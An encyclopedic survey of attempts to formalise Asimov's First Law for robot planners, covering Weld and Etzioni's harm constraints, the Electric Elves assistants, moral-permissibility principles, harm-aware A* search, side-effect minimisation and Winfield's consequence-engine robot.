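# Asimov's First Law as a formal specification for robot planners

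## The First Law and what a robot planner needs to follow it

The Three Laws of Robotics are rules that the American writer Isaac Asimov devised for the robots in his science fiction. Earlier stories had hinted at them, and he set out all three together in "Runaround", which the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* published in March 1942. They run, very nearly in his words:

1. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm.
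2. A robot must obey the orders that people give it, except where an order would conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, so long as this does not conflict with the First or Second Law.

Since 1994 computer scientists have tried to turn the First Law, or some part of it, into a specification, which is a statement of required behaviour precise enough for a program to follow or be checked against. Asimov never needed one for his stories. According to the section *Social and Ethical Consequences* of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, his plots mostly come from the gap between what people intend a robot to do and what it does, or between a literal reading of the Laws and a sensible one. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, went through the stories as if they were engineering trials, and quotes Asimov's admission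 that the Laws held "just enough ambiguity" to give him new stories.

"Runaround" describes a deadlock. A robot called Speedy receives a casually worded order to fetch selenium from a pool on Mercury, where an unforeseen danger threatens it. Because Speedy was expensive, its makers had strengthened the Third Law in its brain. At a certain distance from the pool, the order and the Third Law balance exactly, and Speedy circles the pool at that distance. To break the deadlock, one of the two men waiting for the selenium walks out into the heat and risks his life, because only the First Law outranks the other two.

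### Two clauses of unequal difficulty

The First Law's injury clause forbids a robot to cause harm, and its inaction clause requires the robot to prevent harm that it did not start. In *The Laws Of Robotics*, a podcast episode (Bartneck, 2021), the philosopher Sean Welsh illustrates each clause with an example. Under the injury clause, the robot may not push a child off a bridge into a deep river. Under the inaction clause, a robot on its way to buy milk may not keep walking when it passes a child drowning in a pond, even though nobody has told it to rescue anyone.

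A robot that cannot tell whether an action would hurt somebody can usually refrain from it, so the injury clause leaves the programmer a safe default. The inaction clause removes that default, because doing nothing can also break the rule. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about machines in general. Some writers propose that a machine should not act on its own where people disagree about the right course, and the paper replies that a decision not to act also has a moral side.

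The inaction clause also requires the robot to predict what the person is about to do and what would happen if it stepped in. Welsh's pond is an easy case because the harm has already begun. A child who is only walking towards the water may fall in, stop at the edge or turn round, and the robot may have to decide before it can observe which. Waiting for better evidence leaves less time for a rescue. Clarke also describes this problem, known colloquially as "paralysis by analysis".

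The inaction clause also sets no obvious limit on how much a robot must watch for danger. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) wrote the injury clause as constraints on a planner but largely left the inaction clause alone. They called any attempt to formalise it "fraught with difficulties" in a complex world about which the robot has only partial information. They worried that the robot might turn down useful work and spend all its time scanning for dangers it might be able to prevent.

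Asimov considered cutting the inaction clause. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), people at a research station work for short periods in radiation that does them little harm, and the robots keep rushing in to rescue them needlessly. The station therefore obtains robots that have only the injury clause. But as Clarke retells the argument, such a robot could drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to catch it. Dropping the weight injures nobody if the robot catches it, and failing to catch it is only inaction. The same loophole exists in any program that checks actions one at a time, so even the injury clause has to apply to whole sequences of actions, including the steps that the robot leaves out.

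### States, actions and a search worked by hand

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the present state to a goal. A state is a description of the world at one moment, such as which tile of a grid the robot occupies. An action changes one state into another, for example by moving the robot to a neighbouring tile. A goal is a condition that the robot is to make true. Classical planning, the textbook form that Weld and Etzioni adopted, adds strong assumptions: the robot starts with complete and correct information, every action has a predictable effect, and nothing except the robot changes the world. The last assumption is false if a person is walking about.

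One widely used search method is A* (pronounced "A star"), which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968. For every state *n* that it reaches, A* computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of the cheapest route found so far from the start to *n*, and h(n) is an estimate, called the heuristic, of the cost still to come. The algorithm keeps a list of states that it has reached and not yet examined. It takes the one with the lowest f, adds that state's neighbours to the list (this is called expanding the state), and repeats until the state it takes is the goal.

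Whether the answer is the best one depends on h. A heuristic is consistent if it is zero at the goal and if, for every neighbour n′ of n,

h(n) ≤ c(n, n′) + h(n′)

where c(n, n′) is the cost of the step between them. In words, one step can never reduce the estimate by more than the step costs. It follows that f never falls along a route, since g(n) + c(n, n′) + h(n′) is at least g(n) + h(n). So by the time A* expands a state, it has already found the cheapest way there. Alvarez, Berge and colleagues (2017), in *Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics*, whose simulated robot navigates a grid with A*, impose the same condition under the name "monotonic".

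The usual estimate on a grid is the Manhattan distance, |x₁ − x₂| + |y₁ − y₂|, which is the number of columns plus the number of rows between two tiles. It suits an agent that moves one tile at a time without moving diagonally. Each move adds one to the route's length and changes the Manhattan distance by exactly one, so the heuristic is consistent, and obstacles can only make the true route longer than the estimate. Alvarez and colleagues ruled out diagonal moves partly so that one agent could block another's way.

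The example uses a grid four tiles wide and three high, with each tile written as (column, row), counting from the bottom left. The robot starts at (1,1) and its goal is (4,1). Tile (3,1), between them, is lava, which the robot may not enter. If two tiles have the same f, the search takes the one with the smaller h.

| Step | Tile expanded | g | h | f | Tiles added to the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
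| 1 | (1,1) | 0 | 3 | 3 | (2,1) with f = 3; (1,2) with f = 5 |
| 2 | (2,1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | (2,2) with f = 5 |
| 3 | (2,2) | 2 | 3 | 5 | (3,2) with f = 5; (2,3) with f = 7 |
| 4 | (3,2) | 3 | 2 | 5 | (4,2) with f = 5; (3,3) with f = 7 |
| 5 | (4,2) | 4 | 1 | 5 | (4,1) with f = 5; (4,3) with f = 7 |
| 6 | (4,1) | 5 | 0 | 5 | none: this is the goal |

The search starts with an optimistic estimate of three moves, encounters the lava at step 2, and finds a five-move detour, which is the shortest possible route. It never expands the top row, where every tile on its list has an f of 7.

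All of this keeps the robot out of the lava but doesn't protect anyone else. A program can run the same search from a person's tile to predict their route, but it needs the person's goal as an input and can't observe that goal directly.

### What the program must be given

Before a planner can obey the First Law, its designers have to supply several things that the Law's wording does not provide: definitions of a human being, harm and inaction; models of the world and the person; a set of interventions; and a rule for choosing among them.

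Defining a human is trivial in a simulation. For Alvarez and colleagues, a human is any agent in the program's human class. Outside a simulation, whoever writes the definition has a good deal of power, because it determines whom the Law protects. Clarke points to a late Asimov novel in which the robots realize that narrow definitions could lead to "measureless destruction" and decide to count every member of the species as human.

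Harm is harder to define. Bartneck asked Welsh whether a robot should stop him from eating fast food. Welsh answered that one greasy burger does little damage, but one every night for ten or twenty years might damage the heart, and that a robot that nags about each one is interfering with a person's freedom. Clarke gives the example of Asimov's mind-reading robot, which counts hurt feelings as injury and so tells people whatever they want to hear. People who build working systems mostly avoid the question by tying harm to a physical event at a known place, such as a person stepping onto a lava tile. This makes harm easy to test for, but it means the robot doesn't count frightening or obstructing somebody as harm.

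A definition of inaction has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and account for what the robot could have done. In one story Clarke surveys, a robot that can tell it is powerless to prevent a harm is released from the First Law and need not destroy itself in a hopeless rescue. Alvarez and colleagues count only the failure to attempt to stop the person as inaction, so a robot that tries too late is not considered inactive.

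A robot's model of the world limits what the robot is responsible for. Bartneck recalls a murder scheme from Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun* in which two robots take part without knowingly breaking the Law. One poisons an arrow without knowing that the substance is poison, and the other, also unaware of the poison, hands the arrow to a boy.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, call the model of the person potentially the most challenging part of the design. They are still fairly hopeful, because the model only has to be as elaborate as the robot and its job require. They point to existing examples, including a shopping assistant that predicts when to approach a customer and a nursing robot that estimates how comfortable a patient is while it lifts her. These examples offer limited reassurance, because a wrong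 guess about a shopper does little harm, whereas the inaction clause matters most when someone does something unusual, which is when a model of typical behaviour is likely to be least accurate.

The interventions might include calling out a warning or standing in someone's path. Vanderelst and Winfield argue for a short list, partly for speed and partly because one study of human reasoning found that people seem to weigh only two or three strategies at a time. With a short list, however, the robot can never carry out a rescue that is not on it. Finally, the rule of choice has to rank the outcomes, and the First Law does not specify how to do this in ordinary cases. Clarke mentions the case where two people are in equal danger and the robot can reach only one, and the case where it must choose between a probable small injury to one person and an improbable grave injury to another.

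### The ethical layer, and why researchers borrow the Laws

Several of the systems put the First Law in a separate ethical layer, which checks the actions that the robot's ordinary controller proposes and can block or replace them. Vanderelst and Winfield describe a controller with three levels. The top level sets goals ("deliver the package to room 221"), the middle one breaks each goal into tasks such as opening a door, and the lowest turns tasks into joint movements. The ethical layer sits beside all three. It receives a set of possible behaviours, predicts the consequences of each for the robot and the person, rates the desirability of each prediction with a single number, and sends the results to the controller before the robot moves. How the layer calculates that number determines which ethical rule the robot follows.

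Keeping the layer separate lets it serve as a last check before execution, and engineers can inspect it, or prove things about it, without taking the rest of the robot apart. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes a simpler, related design, the rule-based governor, to which the robot submits each plan for approval. Its weakness is that the designer must decide in advance which rules to include, so none of them may cover a situation that nobody foresaw. A veto alone is often enough for the injury clause, but for the inaction clause the layer must be able to demand or generate new behaviours, because forbidding the robot to go on buying milk does not produce a plan for getting the child out of the pond.

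Few people who build these systems think that robots should run on Asimov's Laws. Nallur reports that the field generally regards the Laws as unsuitable for real use, and Vanderelst and Winfield cite critics who reject them because they can conflict. Vanderelst and Winfield still use the Laws as a demonstration because they deal explicitly with how robots treat people, which a general theory such as utilitarianism does not. Alvarez and colleagues give a different reason, which is that some problems appear only when somebody writes the code. Both reasons seem sound, but they limit what we can conclude from a success. A robot that keeps the First Law in a laboratory is evidence for its architecture but provides little evidence about the merits of the Law.

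The field was still small in 2020. In a survey that year, Tolmeijer and colleagues searched eight databases, followed up the references, and ended with 49 papers describing 48 machines in which ethical behaviour was the main concern. They found it hard to classify the machines by ethical theory. Their assessors never agreed on four of the papers, and of the 18 authors who replied to a draft of the classification, 12 proposed changes, most of them minor. Another 2020 survey, by Nallur, found no accepted way to validate such systems. Builders usually posed a dilemma and checked whether the machine resolved it as they had hoped. Nallur also warned that a single typing error could reverse the order of priorities in Vanderelst and Winfield's robot.

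The first of the main attempts on the First Law itself was Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper, subtitled "a call to arms". *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2001) responded to it. Using an internal simulation, the robot of Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) sometimes put itself at risk to keep a second robot from harm. In 2015 Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Winfield applied model checking, which automatically examines every possible run of a program, to a robot of this kind. Vanderelst and Winfield's humanoid robots and the grid-world robot of Alvarez and colleagues followed in 2017. *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, by Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, then aimed for an ethical layer whose reasoning people could inspect and verify. The most recent attempts give the rule as written instructions to language models that control robots.

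## Harm written as constraints on a plan

Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper opens with two machines that cause damage while obeying an order. A construction robot fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A "softbot", or software robot, is told to bring a disk's usage below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had copied to tape. Neither order mentioned the damage, so a planner that searches only for a way to reach the goal does nothing to avoid it.

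Weld and Etzioni considered several ways to give an agent a reason to avoid harm. A utility function would rank the possible states of the world, but a planner would then have to look for the best plan instead of any adequate one, and in the worst case it would examine every possible plan. Proving in a general logic of time that each action is harmless would also take far too long. Engineers could hand-tune a simple reactive agent, but they would have to do it again for every goal and for every user with a different idea of harm. Weld and Etzioni decided to let users describe harm only with two kinds of constraint, which an ordinary planner can check while it builds a plan. They wanted to show what technical problems the First Law raises and how somebody might solve them, and they did not claim that this was the right way to formalise it.

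### dont-disturb and restore

The stronger constraint is dont-disturb(C), where C is a logical sentence about the world. Let W₀ describe the world at the start and Wⱼ describe it after the j-th action. A sequence of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every way θ of replacing C's variables with particular objects,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

The symbol ⊨ means that the sentence on its right follows from the description on its left. So every instance of C that held at the start must still hold after each action. Weld and Etzioni call an agent "safe" if it guarantees that it will keep all its dont-disturb constraints.

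The "if" at the front of the formula limits its protection to conditions that hold at the start. Suppose C is the condition that a certain user's files are protected from reading. The agent may not expose any of them, but it need not fix a file that was already readable. Any set of dont-disturb constraints is compatible, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all, so constraints can be added without checking for conflicts. If constraints instead required an agent to keep various things true regardless of the starting state, no program could decide in every case whether they were compatible.

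The weaker constraint, restore(C), deals with mess. A plan satisfies it, with respect to the user's goal G, if

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

where Wₙ is the world after the last action and ¬ means "not". The agent may break the condition on the way as long as it holds again at the end, and the agent is excused if the goal itself rules the condition out. Under restore(compressed(f)), for instance, a softbot may uncompress a file to print it and must then compress it again.

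Weld and Etzioni ranked the user's goal below dont-disturb constraints and above restore constraints. A dont-disturb constraint overrides the goal much as the First Law overrides orders in Asimov's stories, so a softbot that can free disk space only by deleting valuable files has to refuse. The formula for restore is slightly narrower than this policy, because it exempts the agent only when the goal contradicts the condition to be restored. If the goal doesn't mention the condition but every plan for achieving the goal leaves the condition unrestored, their planner gives up the restoration it cannot achieve.

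### Deleting a file that has no backup

The disk-space example shows how the planner applies the stronger constraint. The user gives the softbot this rule, in which ∨ means "or":

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

Anything now on tape or on the disk as a file must remain in at least one of those places. The planner then considers rm paper.tex, the Unix command to delete that file. The action has the effect ¬isa(paper.tex, file), meaning that paper.tex stops being a file.

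Before it adds the action, the planner computes violation(E, C) for every effect E and every constraint C to find the conditions under which the effect would break the constraint. The result is "false" if the two can never conflict and "true" if they always do. Here the constraint requires paper.tex to be on tape or still a file. Deletion makes the second condition false, so the test returns ¬written.to.tape(paper.tex), meaning that deletion breaks the constraint exactly when the file is not on tape. If the result is anything except "false", the planner must make one of four repairs.

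| Repair | What the planner does | Outcome for rm paper.tex |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | Accepts the action, because its effect was already true at the start | Impossible: paper.tex exists at the start |
| Confront | If the effect occurs only under some condition S, adds "not S" as a subgoal to achieve before the action | Impossible: the deletion has no such condition |
| Evade | Adds a subgoal so that the circumstances found by the test will not hold after the action | Possible: put the file on tape first |
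| Refuse | Drops the action and looks for another way to the goal | Possible |

To evade, the planner works backwards from what must be true after the deletion, which is that paper.tex is on tape. Deleting a file from the disk does not alter the tape, so paper.tex must be on tape before the deletion, and archiving it becomes a new subgoal. The finished plan copies paper.tex to tape and then deletes it from the disk. If the softbot has no access to a tape drive, it must free the space some other way or refuse the order.

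Each call to the test takes little time, proportional to e × c, where e is the number of separate facts in the action's effects and c is the number of terms in the constraint once it is in a standard form. Refusing takes a fixed time, and disavowing takes time proportional to the size of the initial description. Weld and Etzioni found it harder to estimate how many plans the search would go through. Refusals prune the search and may speed it up, but they can also force the planner to search much deeper for a safe plan, or to search forever.

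The planner first finds a safe plan for the user's goal, without considering mess, and then adds a clean-up goal for each restore constraint that the plan has broken. This can fail when two actions would both achieve the goal, because if the planner picks the one whose mess can't be undone, it never goes back to try the other. Weld and Etzioni met no such case in the examples they investigated, and they credited this to the fact that most actions in kitchens and on computers are reversible. Compressing files is reversible, but injuries often aren't, so a constraint that only requires the agent to put things right by the end suits housekeeping much better than it suits the First Law.

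### Why these assumptions exclude the inaction clause

Classical planning assumes that the agent has complete information and is the sole cause of change, so the inaction clause has nothing to apply to. When the agent stops acting, every condition stays as it was, and no human can move into danger on their own. The agent also has no need to watch for danger, because it already knows everything about the world.

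Adding moving people to the model would not be enough. Suppose a child is in the water when the robot arrives. The condition "the child is out of the water" is false at W₀, so dont-disturb does not cover it, just as it did not cover the file that was already readable. Suppose instead that the child is out of the water when the robot arrives and falls in after a minute. Read literally, the formula requires the child to be out of the water after every step of the robot's plan, whoever caused the fall. But the violation test covers only the effects of the robot's own actions, so the planner would never detect the breach.

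Weld and Etzioni sketched a way to extend their constraints to cover "vigilance", their term for an agent preventing a human from harming herself. They noted that computers already had a primitive form of it in messages asking whether the user really wants to delete all her files. They proposed giving each constraint an extra argument that names whose behaviour it covers. If the argument is "self", the constraint works as before. If it is "Sam", the agent cleans up after Sam and tries to stop him from breaking the safety rules, and if it is "everyone", the agent does this for all other agents.

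They then raised three objections to their own suggestion. First, the agent does not represent what other people are trying to do, so its tidying may undo something they want, and it cannot tell when a person has finished. It might put the flour away while someone is still baking. Second, they conjectured, without testing it, that users would find a vigilant agent extremely annoying. Third, an agent with incomplete information might neglect its work to keep watch, the worry that led them to leave the inaction clause largely alone. Knowing a person's goal would help with the misplaced tidying and probably with the annoyance, since the agent could hold back more often, but it would help less with the neglected work.

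### Assistants that did not know what their users wanted

Seven years later, Pynadath and Tambe replied directly in a paper subtitled "A Response to the Call to Arms". Their setting was Electric Elves, a system of software assistants that a research group at the University of Southern California used for more than six months. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the system in detail. Each member of the group had an assistant called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user to give a talk, order lunch and track the user's location. Despite its sensors, Friday often could not tell where its user was or what the user intended, and the user would not put up with constant questions.

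In the first version Friday learned from examples. It recorded about a dozen facts about each situation together with the action the user preferred, and built a decision tree, a branching set of tests that ends in a choice. A second tree, learned in the same way, determined whether Friday should act alone or ask. When Friday asked and got no answer, it went on waiting, while the other people sat in the meeting room with no idea whether the user was coming. The researchers added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday decided for itself. Performance improved, but when they ran the system around the clock it still made some dramatic mistakes:

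- Tambe's Friday wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its examples.
- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
- One Friday put off a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying a learned rule correctly and took no account of the nuisance to everybody else.
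- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he did not want to give.

These harms are small, but they resemble the difficulty with the inaction clause. Friday wasted other people's time when it waited for the user and made wrong decisions when it acted without the user. Scerri and colleagues concluded that it needed to weigh the harm of a mistake against the harm of delay and to plan several steps ahead. They used a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which each action leads to various next states with given probabilities, and each state or action carries a reward or a penalty. Solving an MDP gives a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state to maximize the expected total of rewards minus penalties.

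A simple strategy is to ask the user, wait until time T, and then decide. Its expected value is

∫₀ᵀ p(t) · [Q_user(t) − D(t)] dt + P(no answer by T) · [Q_agent(T) − D(T)]

where p(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, Q is the expected quality of a decision by the user or the agent, and D is the cost of the delay so far. Suppose the user's decision is worth 10 and Friday's own is worth 4, each minute of waiting costs 1, and a user who answers at all does so after two minutes. If the user answers 60% of the time, asking with a five-minute limit is worth 0.6 × (10 − 2) + 0.4 × (4 − 5) = 4.4, which beats the 4 that Friday gets by deciding at once. If the user answers only half the time, asking is worth 3.5 and Friday should go ahead alone. The full model also lets Friday buy time, for example by postponing the meeting for 15 minutes at a fixed cost.

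The version based on the MDP made many thousands of these decisions over several months, and Scerri and colleagues report that the decisions were consistently sensible. This is mild evidence, because the system's builders were among its users. Some users still wanted a guarantee that Friday would leave the decision to them in particular circumstances, regardless of its calculations. Pynadath and Tambe added four types of safety constraint, which forbid or require certain behaviour, and modified the algorithm to find the best policy that satisfies the constraints. They proved the modified algorithm correct.

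A constraint that can require an action is closer to the inaction clause than anything in the 1994 system. But an agent that does nothing may now break a rule, so the rules are no longer automatically compatible. The person who writes the constraint also has to know in advance which behaviour to require, as in "Ask me before cancelling a meeting". A rule like "prevent harm to me" leaves the agent to discover both the harm and the remedy.

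### Judging a plan by the harm it causes

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, relaxed the assumption that only the agent changes the world. Their planning language includes exogenous actions, which happen by themselves at set times if their preconditions hold. It also assigns a number to every fact, negative if the fact is morally bad. They used these additions to define when a plan causes harm, based on what would have happened without parts of the plan.

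Under the do-no-harm principle, a plan is permissible if every bad fact in its final state would still be there no matter which of the plan's actions were removed. To check this, a program replaces the removed actions with one that does nothing, and skips any later action that has become impossible. If removing some set of actions avoids the harm, the plan counts as its cause.

The principle tests every subset of a plan's actions because comparing the whole plan with doing nothing can miss harm. Suppose a robot pulls a child out of a pond and then pushes the child back in. The plan leaves the child no worse off than doing nothing would, but removing only the push would leave the child safe, so the principle rules the plan out. It also closes the dropped-weight loophole from "Little Lost Robot", because nobody would have been hurt without the drop.

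A robot that does nothing always passes the do-no-harm test. To cover inaction, Lindner and colleagues defined a stricter "Asimovian principle", under which a plan is permissible only if no alternative plan would have avoided any of the bad facts in its final state. They compared the principles on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever that diverts it towards one person. Do-no-harm allows doing nothing but forbids pulling the lever, because the one person would otherwise live. The Asimovian principle forbids both choices, because each leads to a death that the other would have prevented.

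That result follows from how the definition treats harms one at a time. A death is avoidable if any plan avoids it, even a plan that kills more people, so when two harms compete, every plan is impermissible under the Asimovian principle, which gives no way to rank them. The survey *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) similarly objects that "do no harm" in general gives no clear guidance when harm is inevitable. The objection is too strong for the version by Lindner and colleagues, because that version disregards harm that would have happened anyway and always allows the robot to do nothing. It applies fully to the version that includes the inaction clause.

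Because each principle is a formula, a program can evaluate it over a plan and report which part failed. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) uses this to explain verdicts to people. If a principle forbids inherently bad actions and the plan includes a lie, the program can report the lie as the reason for rejecting the plan.

The exogenous actions make it possible to state the inaction clause, but the planner knows from the outset when they will happen, including where the trolley will be at a given time. To account for a person in the same way, a planner would need to know in advance what the person will do and when.

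### Searching for a harmless plan

Judging a finished plan is easier than finding a good one, but it still takes a lot of computation. A plan with n actions has 2ⁿ subsets. A program can show that a plan is impermissible by producing one subset that avoids the harm, but to show that it is permissible, the program may have to try every subset. Computer scientists call the hardest problems with this pattern co-NP-complete, and nobody knows a method that solves them quickly in every case.

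Benninger (2018), in *Moral Planning*, a student project at the University of Freiburg that Lindner and Mattmüller supervised, built the do-no-harm principle into A* search. The ordinary A* formula gets a third term:

f(n) = g(n) + ω · m(n) + h(n)

Here m(n) is the number of avoidable bad facts in state n, and ω is a weight greater than 1. To find m(n), the program compares the plan so far with every shortened version and takes the largest number of bad facts that any one version avoids. States with avoidable harm get a higher f, so the search puts off expanding them. It cannot discard them, because the principle applies only to the final state and a later action may undo the damage. When the search reaches the goal, a separate check rejects the plan if it is impermissible. The extra term can make f overestimate the length of a route, so A* no longer guarantees the shortest permissible plan.

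Benninger tested the method on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes crates onto marked squares. He added a cat, which dies if the player or a crate moves onto its square, and a train, which crashes if a crate is on the track when it passes. Ordinary A* always produced a short plan, which killed the cat in three of the four puzzles and wrecked the train in the other. In the third puzzle, its plan took 5 moves, while the shortest harmless plan that any version found took 22.

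Checking for harm made planning far slower. On the fourth puzzle, which also had an unavoidable train crash at the start, ordinary A* finished in 0.003 seconds, while the three versions that calculated m(n) in full did not finish within an hour. A cruder version, which counted every bad fact whether or not the player had caused it, took about 13 minutes with the same heuristic. Leaving the search unguided and rejecting harmful plans only once they reached the goal worked nearly as well. Most bad plans fail the first comparison, which is with doing nothing, so thousands can be rejected quickly. But confirming the good 22-move plan required checking more than four million shortened versions of it.

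The project also showed that the definition has a strange consequence. In one puzzle, a crate is on the track from the start, and the player's plan walks past it to push a different crate. If the player had waited instead of taking the first step, the same later moves would have pushed the first crate clear and saved the train. So the plan counts as causing the crash, even though the crash would also have happened if the player had done nothing. A rule meant to cover only harm a robot causes therefore also covers a few failures to rescue, depending on which moves the plan includes. Benninger's main program missed this case. Its moves named exact squares, so removing one step made the next ones impossible, and the program skipped them. Rewriting the puzzle fixed the error, but preparing the input then took almost 33 seconds instead of a fraction of a second.

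Benninger suggested banning temporary harm as well, which would let the search discard a harmful state permanently. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) study planning under such a ban, where a stated condition must be false throughout the plan. Their planner learns during the search which states lead inevitably to a violation, so it can turn back before the violation occurs. In a large experiment, their techniques often outperformed simply discarding each state that breaks the rule. The ban is stricter than dont-disturb, which allows harm already present at the start. This makes the ban better suited to dangers that a robot must never be near.

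### Harm as what others can no longer do

All these planners need someone to mark in advance which facts are bad. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) start from the concern that no one will mark them all. They define a side effect as any change a plan causes that the goal does not require, and they look for plans that minimize side effects.

Their simplest measure counts the facts that end up different from the start, apart from those the goal asks for. This is close to placing a restore constraint on every fact in the model and letting the planner count the breaches. It does not distinguish a broken vase from a vase that somebody has moved an inch. Their better measures count what other agents lose. A plan has a goal side effect on an agent if the agent could have reached some goal before the plan and can't reach it afterwards. For a list H of possible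 goals and the agents who might pursue them, the score of a plan π is

Σ w(G, i) · I(agent i cannot reach G after π)

where the sum runs over the pairs (G, i) in H, w is the weight of each pair, and I is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. A third measure, the policy side effect, counts the cases where an agent can no longer reach its goal by the method it had in mind, even if another method would still work.

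The main example is a robot truck that has to reach a factory on a grid it shares with a beaver and a raccoon. Each tile the truck touches becomes contaminated with oil, and the animals cannot enter it afterwards. The truck can clean up to three tiles. The beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and the raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. Klassen and colleagues report these results, with a dash where they give no figure:

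| What the planner minimises | Facts changed | Animals' plans blocked, out of 3 | Animals' goals blocked, out of 3 | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond ordinary planning | 17 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 s |
| Facts changed | 13 | 3 | 3 | 20.2 s |
| Plans blocked | – | 1 | – | 6.5 s |
| Goals blocked | – | – | 1 | 38.0 s |

Minimising the number of changed facts resulted in four fewer changes but helped no animal. In another test problem, it blocked a goal that ordinary planning had left achievable. The number of changes is therefore a poor measure of harm.

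To minimise blocked goals, Klassen and colleagues rewrite the problem so that a standard planner can solve it. The planner first reaches the truck's goal and saves a copy of the resulting state. It then searches for a way for each animal in turn to reach its goal, resetting the world to the saved copy before the next attempt. Each goal it abandons adds a penalty equal to that goal's weight. The plan with the smallest total penalty leaves the most valuable set of goals within reach. Weld and Etzioni had avoided this kind of optimisation because of the computation it requires, and across all the test problems it took at least ten times as long as ordinary planning.

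The method partly answers the objection that an agent does not know what other people want, because the planner needs only a list of possible goals, which it can weight by probability. The method also treats the loss of options as a harm in itself, which matters for robots that restrict people to protect them. But someone still has to write the list, and Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot protecting the goals on it could do more damage to goals that are missing.

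The planner can also protect only what its model can describe. If the model has no symbol for a broken vase, no constraint or score can protect the vase. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen and colleagues, 2022) argues that underspecified goals may become an important problem for future planners of this type. It suggests that planners have largely avoided the problem so far because people write their models by hand for narrow tasks, often without the vocabulary for side effects, and that models learned from data would be broader. Broader models will still have gaps. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) treats some incompleteness as inevitable for any system outside a closed setting, so such systems cannot meet the 1994 assumption of complete information.

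Finally, the agents in the truck's world take turns, so an animal moves only after the truck has completed its plan. The model can't represent a beaver crossing the road while the truck is driving, and the truck never has to brake for one. To protect someone who is moving at the same time, a robot has to keep predicting where that person will be. Later builders did this by simulating each possible action instead of checking a finished plan against logical conditions.

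## Predicting harm by simulating each possible action

*Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a small wheeled robot with a consequence engine, an ethical layer that simulates each possible action and scores the outcome for the robot and for people. The engine repeats this process every half second.

### One cycle of the consequence engine

The robot was an e-puck, a simple mobile robot designed for teaching engineering. A second e-puck, called the proxy human, stood in for a person. The arena measured 2.2 by 1.8 metres and contained a "hole" 60 centimetres square that existed only in software. The proxy human could not detect the hole. It drove straight ahead and swerved if its infrared sensors picked up an obstacle.

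Each cycle has four steps:

1. A tracking system supplies the position and heading of both robots.
2. The engine simulates each candidate action ten seconds ahead, moving the robot and the proxy human together. It assumes that the proxy human will keep its present speed and heading.
3. The engine scores each simulated outcome for danger to the robot and to the proxy human.
4. A rule ranks the actions, and the robot's controller carries out the best one.

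Computing speed limited the number of candidate actions. The simulator ran on a laptop about 600 times faster than real time, so half a second of computing produced 300 seconds of simulated movement, enough for 30 actions of ten seconds each. Winfield and colleagues had the robot consider driving to each point on a six-by-five grid, which covered one square metre around the hole and the robot's goal. A grid over the whole arena would have taken too long to simulate.

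Looking only ten seconds ahead also limits how early the robot can respond. In that time the proxy human travels 70 centimetres and the robot at most a metre. The engine therefore cannot predict a fall until the proxy human is within 70 centimetres of the hole, and by then the robot can help only if it can block the way by driving a metre or less. The robot also cannot respond to a new hazard, because Winfield and colleagues programmed the arena's layout into the simulation in advance.

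### Why the robot chooses to collide with the person

Winfield and colleagues explain the scoring with a simpler example, in which a robot and a human are both approaching a hole. The robot has four possible actions, and each outcome gets a danger value: 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into the hole.

| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the human | Predicted outcome |
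|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, but the human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, but the human falls in |

The robot then applies an if-then rule:

- If the human is equally safe whichever action the robot takes, choose from the actions that are safe for the robot.
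- Otherwise, choose the action that leaves the human in the least danger.

Here the human's values are 10, 10, 4 and 10. They are not all equal, so the "otherwise" part of the rule applies. The lowest value is 4, so the robot turns right and collides with the human. If the human were standing well away from the hole, all four values would be equal, and the robot would turn left or stand still.

Under the rule, a one-point difference in the human's danger outweighs any danger to the robot, just as the First Law outranks the Third. Within the First Law, the robot breaks the injury clause to satisfy the inaction clause, and Winfield and colleagues accept that a rescue may sometimes require this. The "Asimovian principle" of Lindner and colleagues would forbid all four actions, because each leads to a harm that another would have avoided. The robot avoids this deadlock because a bump has a lower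 danger value than a fall.

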